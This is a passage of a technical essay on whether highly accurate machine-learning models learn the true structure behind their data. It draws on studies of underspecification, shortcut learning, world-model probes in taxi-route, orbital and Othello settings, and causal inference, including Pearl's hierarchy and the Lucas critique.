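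An estate agent who only wants valuations could use any of the ten formulas, but an economist who took a zero weight on dining rooms as evidence that they don't affect prices might have reached the opposite conclusion from another sample. Mullainathan and Spiess give a more serious example, in which someone treats the weight on race in a wage model as a measure of discrimination. LASSO could set that weight to zero simply because other variables are good substitutes for race.

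This problem becomes visible only when somebody refits the model, because each formula is clear about which variables it uses and all ten pass a test of accuracy. In an ordinary regression, large standard errors would reveal the overlap between variables, but LASSO normally comes without them. LASSO does find the right variables when only a few matter and none of the irrelevant ones is even moderately related to those few. Mullainathan and Spiess doubt that house-price data meet these conditions.

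### When only the random seed differs

The ten house-price models had different training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models can differ even when they share the same data and code. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar error on held-out data.

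One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. In the standard equations, β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. Suppose one model has β = 0.3 and D = 10, and another has β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early counts equally well. But in the first model each early patient infects an average of three people and 30% of the population is infected at the peak, while in the second each infects an average of 1.4 people and less than 5% is infected at the peak. The forecast can depend on the value of D at which the fitting procedure starts.

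Both models have the right equations, so checking their form would not help. But a doctor who knew that patients are infectious for about two days could immediately reject the first model. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists use such outside information, including studies of how the virus develops in patients and how often people meet.

Nobody can list all the good solutions for a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled them. They trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random steps in training. They confirmed that the copies had almost the same held-out accuracy, then ran stress tests on them, using inputs designed to probe something the ordinary test does not cover.

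One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. It also used 30 copies of BiT, a larger network. The BiT copies shared a starting point trained on many more images and differed only in the final stage of training. The stress tests were ImageNet photographs with severe artificial damage and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

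| Test | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy among the ResNet-50 copies was more than 20 times as large on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs had no detectable correlation with accuracy on the damaged images, so a developer could not have used it to pick the robust copies. On ObjectNet, however, the BiT copies that scored better on ordinary photographs did tend to do better. Equally accurate copies also disagreed about individual images. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary test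 photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet. If models for assessing loans disagreed as often as these copies did on ordinary photographs, the outcome for about one applicant in six would depend on the random seed.

In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters, five times from scratch, then adapted each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The 100 resulting models were right in 96.0% to 96.5% of cases. The stress test used sentences whose wording was enough to identify the right person, though stereotypes about who does which job might also sway a model. For each model, the researchers measured how much the pronoun's gender changed its answer for each profession, and compared this with the share of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and from 0.3 to 0.7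 on a different task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. In neither task did a model's accuracy reliably indicate how strongly it relied on gender.

The evidence from medicine is weaker. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a model for skin conditions also seemed to vary in how well they worked on different skin types, but most of that variation could be due to chance.

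Better outcome tests revealed all of these differences without anyone looking inside a network. But someone first had to think of testing for pixelation, or for gender and professions. A developer who trains one model and checks only its held-out accuracy will not know whether it is one of the better or worse copies.

Noise is probably not the main reason the image classifiers differ, since a photograph of a dog usually leaves little doubt that it shows a dog. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and ImageNet about 1.3 million training images, so many settings of the parameters fit the images equally well. All of these models date from 2020 or earlier, so their exact figures should not be applied to current ones. Repeating the experiment on the largest current language models would be very expensive, because it requires many complete training runs. Size alone may not solve the problem,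 since BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test but its copies differed more from one another on images with altered contrast.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Training with a different random seed can produce a model without a particular fault. But sometimes every accurate model has the same fault, because the fault improves the test score.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case from the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system that learned readable rules had found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This was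 true in the records because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. Without that treatment, they would have been at much higher risk than other patients.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns they did not know about. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers the risk but allowed them to change the weight by hand.

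Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and a term for each of ten pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). Doctors could examine each term separately. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. The researchers suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it. They also noticed that the curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 because no patient had a recorded value in that range. The hospitals had apparently coded every normal heart rate as 0.

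London, in his defence of accuracy in medicine, replied that the prediction about asthma was correct. Asthma patients who received the usual care were less likely to die, so a model that ranks patients by their risk under usual care should rank them low. Such a model could help find people who need more than the usual care. He also pointed out that everybody's outcome depends on how doctors treated them, so there is no reason to single out asthma. If the data had included full details of treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. In his view, the case supports his rule that a model should be used only for tasks it has been validated for, and does not show that people need to be able to read the model.

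Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% die without it, and that a hospital sends home anyone whose predicted risk is below 8%. The model correctly predicts 5% for the asthma patients, so the hospital sends them home, and 25% of them die. London is right about the prediction, but the project's stated aim was to decide whom to admit, and admission changes the care patients receive. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the decision affects the outcome, so the hospital cannot base it on a forecast alone.

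London's point about treatment is also an objection to the repair. Setting the asthma term to zero, or to a positive value that doctors find plausible, leaves 55 other terms that still reflect the care patients received. The edited model is safer for people with asthma, but it does not estimate what anyone's risk would be without treatment.

Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the fault, because the new patients would have received the same care. If anything, removing the asthma term should make the score slightly worse. A trial in which the model's advice determined who was admitted could have revealed the fault, but possibly only after some patients had died. Inspecting the model revealed it without risk to anyone, but only because the doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous. The team found the pattern in a readable model, not the one they had hoped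 to use, so the case supports fitting a readable model to the same data as a check. It does not show that hospitals should never use an opaque model. Someone who asked how hospitals treated each group of patients might have spotted the problem without any model.

### X-rays that reveal where they came from

The chest X-ray networks described earlier had a similar fault, which researchers call shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but doesn't reliably predict it elsewhere. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied the approach of several published systems for detecting COVID-19. Their 408 positive images came from an online collection drawn largely from figures in scientific papers, and their 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital system.

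In one pair of images, swapping the side markers divided the network's predicted odds that the infected patient had COVID-19 by about 280 and multiplied the odds for the uninfected patient by about a million. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

The drop in performance at other hospitals showed that something was wrong, and the researchers ruled out some harmless explanations. Simpler models did no better, and the drop remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it. Networks trained on images from a single region of Spain, which seemed a fairer source, also did badly elsewhere.

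The test on other hospitals could still have made the networks look better than they were, because some shortcuts, such as the position of the patient, worked in both sets of images. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease. They inferred this from several experiments and did not measure the share directly, but the editing experiments do show that the networks used irrelevant features. The simplest check would have been to look at where the images came from before training the networks. The problem was predictable because all the positive images came from one place and all the negative ones from another.

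Later researchers have put more effort into checking the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test for one kind of shortcut. If a classifier that responds only to sharpness can separate the positive images from the negative ones, a diagnostic model could use sharpness too. The method found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though these might still contain other kinds. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, presents software that checks large image collections before training and suggests images for a person to review. According to the paper, the problem is not limited to COVID-19 or to particular types of network, and adding more data does not necessarily help.

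### Faults passed on from shared models

Many developers now start from a general-purpose network that someone else trained without labels for any particular task. A shortcut in that network can affect every system built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people watching him.

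In one test, they built a COVID-19 classifier from the output of PubMedCLIP, a network trained on a very large collection of medical images. They used 2,597 X-rays from the same American hospital system and 535 from the same online collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It was right about every image from the hospital system, none of which showed a COVID-19 case. In the online collection, it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients who did not have the disease.

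Kauffmann and colleagues then used a method that traces the similarity between two images, as PubMedCLIP represents them, back to parts of each image. For pairs of infected patients, much of the similarity came from text printed on the X-rays. Scoring the model separately on images from each source would also have revealed the fault, but unlike the inspection, it would have required a record of where the images came from.

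The researchers found different shortcuts in general-purpose image networks. CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner, while two other networks, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, responded to the truck itself. When they added the logo to every picture in a set of trucks, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. On pictures of fish, all three networks responded to the people rather than the fish.

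The last of their cases comes from factory inspection, where a program must spot defective products after training only on images of good ones. Their simple detector measures how far a new image is from the most similar images of good products, and flags it if the distance is large. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, was 0.92 out of 1. The researchers found that the detector responded mostly to real defects but also to fine detail in the background. They then switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths out such detail. The distances became smaller, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score fell to 0.80.

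*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported these effects in every anomaly detector it examined, before Kauffmann and colleagues said they were the first to show that the effects are widespread in unsupervised learning. Each detector had its own faults, and combining several detectors reduced the problem. A factory could have discovered the weakness by testing its detector with a different resizing method. But because the new method improved the images, few engineers would have thought to run that test until inspecting the detector gave them a reason to.

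## Do highly accurate models learn the laws behind their data?

Nobody knows all the causes of a pneumonia death or a house price, so it is hard to check whether an accurate model has learned them. The rules of a simulation or a board game are known because people wrote them, so researchers can compare them with what a model does. They use these settings to test whether a model that predicts almost perfectly must have a world model, meaning an internal representation of the state and rules of the process it predicts. Several networks with near-perfect scores have failed tests for a world model, but later work found that some of them had learned more than the tests suggested.

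### A street map of Manhattan

A model can make legal moves in a game without keeping track of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a simplified Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. If the columns are tall, a program that picks one at random, ignoring all earlier moves, almost always makes a legal move. When each column has room for 1,000 discs, its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

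The researchers therefore compared longer sequences of moves. If two routes through a city end at the same place, a model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both. If they end at different places, the two sets of allowed continuations should differ.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. The next turn the models predicted was legal nearly 100% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' outputs had streets at impossible angles and flyovers above other streets, and the models' route planning broke down when the researchers forced detours. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real map.

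In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined one of these models, trained on random walks through the city, and found an accurate map inside it. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. For 99.6% of intersections, the reading was right at least 90% of the time. To check whether the model uses this information, they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the correct move from the new position in more than half of the trials.

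Most of the model's errors occurred because it lost track of its position on long, unusual routes, where its overlapping representations of different intersections interfered with each other. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised the success rate on rides with detours from 63% to 72%. The reconstructed map could not show whether the model had a wrong map or had lost its place on a correct one.

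The original conclusion holds up better for models trained on more sensible routes. A network of the same size trained on near-shortest routes passed the 90% test for only 17% of intersections and succeeded on 0.2% of rides with detours. It was trained on about a third as many rides, but Beckmann and colleagues think the type of data matters most. The training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) obtained a more coherent map from Manhattan taxi rides by also training the network to predict its own next internal state.

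### The inductive bias probe

The street-map tests examined a finished model's outputs, whereas *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined what a model learns from a small amount of new data. Someone who knows Newton's laws can infer a lot from a few observations of a planet, and those inferences will be consistent with the laws. A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some patterns over others when the data fit several. The paper's "inductive bias probe" tests whether a model favours patterns that depend on the true state of the world.

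One of their small worlds is a line of five positions. The input is a sequence of moves (left, right or stay), and the state is the position where the sequence ends. The probe works as follows:

1. Give each position a label of 0 or 1 at random, and label 100 sequences according to where they end.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained model on these examples, which means training it a little further on the new task.
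3. Record the copy's predictions for sequences outside the small dataset.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 copies.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of sequences across all the copies.

Let φ(x) be the state that sequence x leads to, and m(x) the prediction of a fine-tuned copy. The two measures are

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

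R-IB is high if sequences that end in the same state get the same prediction. D-IB is high if sequences that end in different states tend to get different predictions. Both are necessary, because a model that always predicts 1 would score perfectly on R-IB and fail D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Neither measures accuracy. If a position is missing from the small dataset, either label is acceptable as long as every sequence ending there gets the same one.

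All five types of network tested made only legal moves on the line of five positions. But the transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were higher for shorter lines. MIT's article about the work, *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, likewise reports that the systems succeeded in the simplest cases but quickly got worse as the cases became more complex.

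### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which predicted the planets' positions very well but did not explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between the Sun and the planet:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits would also make the step from Kepler to Newton.

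They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of tokens, the discrete units that a language model processes. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 20 billion tokens to predict the next token. On held-out orbits, its R² was above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

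The state of a solar system consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so two systems are rarely in exactly the same state. The researchers therefore compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple learner given the true state as input. When the oracle makes similar predictions for two orbits, a model with the right inductive bias should too. After fine-tuning on 100 small datasets, the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

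They also tested the model directly on force by fine-tuning it on 1% of the true force vectors in our solar system. It predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. They did this for five data samples, which they called galaxies.

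| Sample | Formula that best fitted the transformer's force predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

All five are wrong, and three leave out distance. The same search did find Newton's law every time when given the oracle's predictions. The oracle only copied from the two most similar states in its data, so a learner with the right state could pass without being sophisticated.

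Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the transformer doesn't follow Newton's law. The samples were random selections of points from the same test set, and the predictions all came from the same fine-tuned model. When no short formula fits well, a search may return a different poor fit each time. The second formula is a likely example. The simulated planets all have less than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so if m₁ is in solar masses, the formula is practically a constant.

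The researchers also checked whether the small size of the planets had made the problem too hard. They trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the search returned a force law proportional to m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong.

### How much of an Othello board does a model need?

A model may learn only as much of a system's state as its task requires. In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip each other's discs. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from 20 million games, without showing them a board. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones.

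This suggested that the networks group boards by which moves are legal. To test the idea, the researchers split the pairs of different boards by whether both boards had the same legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the other pairs, so it was worse at distinguishing boards that allowed the same next moves.

Other evidence indicates that Othello models do represent most of the board. Researchers often look for such information with a probe in the more usual sense, a small model trained to read a quantity from another model's activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applied one to Othello-GPT, an earlier network. The probe identified whether each square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's with an accuracy of 0.99. Some of that accuracy is possible without tracking flips, so the paper used a board on which discs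 never change colour as a baseline. The probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. Earlier experiments summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) found that editing the represented board also changes the network's moves.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. Errors in predicting the next move train the network to represent the squares that affect that move. A square that has no effect now may matter later, so training on later moves somewhat encourages the network to represent it early. The network also uses the same parameters at every stage of the game, so what it learns for one stage carries over to others. As this explanation predicts, probes could decode the currently irrelevant squares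 better than chance but less well than the relevant ones.

The 2025 experiments suggest that training on Othello taught the transformer something about the board. When fine-tuned to judge which player had more discs, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a copy that started from random parameters. Yet on the inductive bias probe, its R-IB was no higher than the untrained copy's (0.70 and 0.71), and its D-IB was lower (0.62 and 0.84). The probe can therefore miss knowledge that helps with a new task, although Vafa and colleagues found that, across network types, better probe scores went with better performance on such tasks.

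A model can learn a game well enough for ordinary play and still fail against opponents designed to expose its errors. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested 24 chess models against such opponents. For most of the models, at least one opponent succeeded in close to 100% of games.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbital transformer had not learned about force. They first blamed the 7,000 bins. At the start of training, the network represents each bin by its own random list of numbers, so two neighbouring bins are no more alike than two at opposite ends of the solar system. The network must learn from the data which bins are close together. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from these numbers had an R² of only about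 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without precise positions, the network would struggle to calculate a planet's distance from the Sun.

In a simpler experiment with waves, the quality of the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

where D is the amount of training data and V the number of bins. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

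Liu and colleagues then removed the bins and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Without bins, small errors built up as the network predicted from its own earlier predictions, and planets fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network more robust to such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, the networks without bins predicted better than those with bins at every dataset size tested.

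The models still did not learn forces precisely until the researchers changed how many past positions they could use. The table shows how well a linear probe could read different quantities from the models' activations.

| Past positions available | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force | Error on long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 | lower |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 | higher |

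With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue along it. With only two, it has too little information to do that. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give the next position as approximately

next ≈ 2 · current − previous + acceleration · Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the Sun's pull. To predict well, a network given only two positions therefore has to calculate something close to the force.

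The same equation helps explain why this network is worse at long forecasts. If the current and previous positions each have an independent error of 0.01, the straight-line part of the prediction has a typical error of about 0.022. In the units of this experiment, the Sun's pull on a planet at a distance of 1 contributes only 0.04 per step. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out much of this error. A developer who chose between the two networks by their long forecasts would therefore choose the one that fits ellipses.

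Calling the other network Newtonian requires some caution. Liu and colleagues used one planet at a time and the same solar mass throughout, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. They also acknowledge that a linear probe can find only what the researcher thinks to look for, and that the network does not output an equation.

### Did the test erase the physics?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to the orbital experiment, which is that fine-tuning changes a network's parameters and so may destroy the knowledge the researcher wants to measure. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear probe to its activations. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar physical conditions, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05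 after full fine-tuning. A linear formula applied directly to the positions reached only 0.45, so the network itself had carried out much of the force calculation.

They found that fine-tuning made a planet's speed and distance from the star harder to read from the network, but did not have this effect on the masses. They attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. This explanation is plausible for the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It is less convincing for the formulas in the earlier table, because Vafa and colleagues describe fine-tuning on 9,000 systems whose stars had between half and five times the Sun's mass.

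The evidence that the unchanged network contains Newton's law is also incomplete. The best formula Internò and colleagues recovered was 0.1/r² plus an unexplained sine term, without the two masses multiplying 1/r² as they should. In their simplest candidate formula, gravity grew stronger with distance. The probe's correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its predictions for Uranus were off by about 70%. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, and the networks that fitted ellipses had reached about 0.9 for force. The datasets differ, but a probe could do this well on a network that mainly represents ellipses.

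Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a supernova simulation, none of the networks Internò and colleagues tested predicted the explosion well, and the probe could not recover the energy, with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, presumably because the network learned to predict the energy during fine-tuning.

The two orbital results are compatible if the network encodes some information about force but does not use it when learning a new task. To find out what the network encodes, a researcher should examine it without further training. An engineer who plans to fine-tune the network will care more about how it behaves afterwards, so the failure that Vafa and colleagues found matters to the engineer regardless of what the network encoded before.

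### Is the ellipse model wrong?

Under Newton's law, a single planet orbiting an undisturbed star follows an exact ellipse. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every orbit in their main dataset was an ellipse. They generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time. A network that stores the shape of each ellipse therefore matches the program that produced its data at least as closely as a network that calculates forces does. If structural correctness means matching whatever produced the data, such a network is hard to call wrong.

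It is less general, however. Kepler also found how the time a planet takes to go round depends on the size of its orbit. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that a network trained on simulated orbits recovered this rule almost perfectly, in the form

f = a^(−3/2) / 2π

where f is the number of orbits per unit of time and a is half the length of the ellipse. Newton's law gives f = √(GM/a³) / 2π, where M is the mass of the star. The two agree when GM is 1, but around a star four times as heavy, a planet on the same orbit goes round twice as often.

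The difference matters most when something disturbs the orbit. If the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would be moving at exactly escape speed and would never return. A model that continues the old circle would still predict its return. The two-position network of Liu and colleagues would probably also fail, because it has learned to predict orbits for only one value of the Sun's mass. It should do better if a passing object gave the planet a sudden push, since two positions recorded after the push contain all the information it needs. The 100-position network would still be fitting an ellipse to positions from before the push. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning the underlying mechanism is what allows a model to handle radically new conditions, but they call this speculation.

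Friedman would have counted the conditions under which the ellipses hold as part of the theory. An astronomer predicting the motion of undisturbed planets will get better forecasts from the ellipse model. Someone planning a rocket burn needs a model that represents forces, and they cannot tell from a test on undisturbed orbits whether they have one.

### From small worlds to large models

These experiments provide a clear exception to the claim that near-perfect prediction guarantees a model of the underlying law, which is enough to refute it, but they do not establish how often such exceptions occur. Other small networks have learned the method a physicist would use. A research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes transformers trained on a simple oscillator that calculated its motion with the matrix exponential, a standard tool for the job. Bao, Lai and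 Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, found that their networks used the recent record to estimate how a whole range of possible states would move forward in time, a strategy that uses neither orbits nor forces.

Unlike all of these networks, large language models are trained on text that includes physics textbooks. They can state Newton's law, but they may not recognise when it applies. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this on three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the missing values. Most of the predictions across five solar systems were poor. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

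Language models can also write down the law they infer. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a language-model agent investigated an invented two-dimensional world and correctly concluded that gravity there falls off as 1/r instead of 1/r². It missed a constant force pushing everything north, and the grader gave its explanation 4 out of 10. Anyone who knew the rules of that world could see both the correct part and the omission by reading the explanation. Finding a similar omission in what the orbital transformer learned would take a separate investigation.

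Such tests are much harder to run where nobody knows the rules. The inductive bias probe needs a proposed world model for comparison, which Vafa and colleagues list as a limitation. A biologist who finds a neat rule inside a network trained on proteins has no equivalent of Newton's law to check it against, and would have to test the rule on real proteins.

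## Would accuracy tests under more varied conditions be enough?

A defender of accuracy as a test can accept all the failures described so far and still see no need to look inside a model. The X-ray networks predicted worse at new hospitals, and the predictor 2·x2 went wrong when someone changed the chart without changing the dose. Each fault caused prediction errors under some condition, so testers could have found it by measuring accuracy under more conditions. If two models predicted equally well in every situation that could arise, including those that people create on purpose, the choice between them would make little practical difference to a hospital's forecasts.

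Accuracy tests under more varied conditions require outcomes from those conditions, and getting them is difficult. Records from the old conditions are often a poor substitute.

### What records cannot show about interventions

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) divides questions about cause and effect into three layers, a hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first layer contains questions about seeing, such as how many patients who took a drug survived. The second contains questions about doing, such as how many would survive if doctors gave the drug to everyone. The third contains questions about imagining, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug.

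In one of their examples, a quarter of an invented population has a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient who takes it, but everyone else who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Only resistant people have hypertension, and doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without. Most patients who take the drug are therefore people it helps.

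| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in the hospital's records | 74% | 32% |
| Survival if doctors treated everyone the same way | 25% | 40% |

A model trained on the records would correctly predict that 74% of treated patients survive, and a test on more records would confirm it. But an official who took this as a reason to treat everyone would reduce overall survival from 44% to 25%.

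Records of who took the drug and who survived would look the same if doctors had given it to a random 29% of patients and it really had raised survival from 32% to 74%. More records of this kind would never distinguish the two possibilities. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this, the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost any system of causes, there is another that matches it at one layer and differs from it at a higher one. A system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception, and there are no exceptions when the two layers are seeing and doing.

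A lot of information can be missing. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems of n variables in which a fixed amount of information describes everything an observer could see, but describing the effects of interventions takes an amount that grows with n².

None of this makes it impossible to learn about causes from records, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. Suppose the records also show who had hypertension, and an analyst knows that doctors considered nothing else that bears on survival. All the treated patients with hypertension survived, but only 1.6% of those without it. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the population gives

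0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25

which is the correct survival rate if everyone took the drug. The analyst had to learn how the doctors made their decisions from somewhere other than the records, for example by asking them.

### When people respond to the policy

An intervention can change the relationship that a model has learned. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) to the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The models implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas agreed that they forecast the economy well in the short term, but argued that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. The numbers in the models summarise people's decisions, which depend on their expectations, and a new policy changes what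 it makes sense to expect.

His first example is consumer spending. Suppose people spend a fraction k of what they regard as their long-run income, and value next year's income at β times this year's. They judge from experience how long a change in income is likely to last. Under the theory that Lucas uses, an extra dollar of income this year raises this year's spending by

k · (1 − β·λ)

where λ is close to 1 if past changes in income were mostly temporary and close to 0 if they mostly lasted. With k = 0.9, β = 0.95 and λ = 0.6, people spend 39 cents of the extra dollar, and a model fitted to past data will find that number. If the government now sends out a payment and announces that it will never be repeated, people will spend only 4.5 cents of each dollar. If it announces a permanent tax cut, they will spend 90 cents. The estimate of 39 cents was right for the mixture of temporary and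 lasting changes in the past, but is wrong for both policies.

Lucas noticed that forecasters acted as if the relationships in their equations changed over time. They mostly ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated the equations often, and adjusted them after a run of errors in the same direction. These habits improve the next forecast but don't make the model better at predicting the effects of an untried policy. Testing on more years of history would not help much either, because the new policy was not in force in any of those years. Economists still disagree about how much people change their behaviour in practice when policy changes.

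### What an agent must know to cope with change

Mathematical results about agents, meaning programs that choose actions to achieve a goal, also support wider testing. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes well with enough different interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

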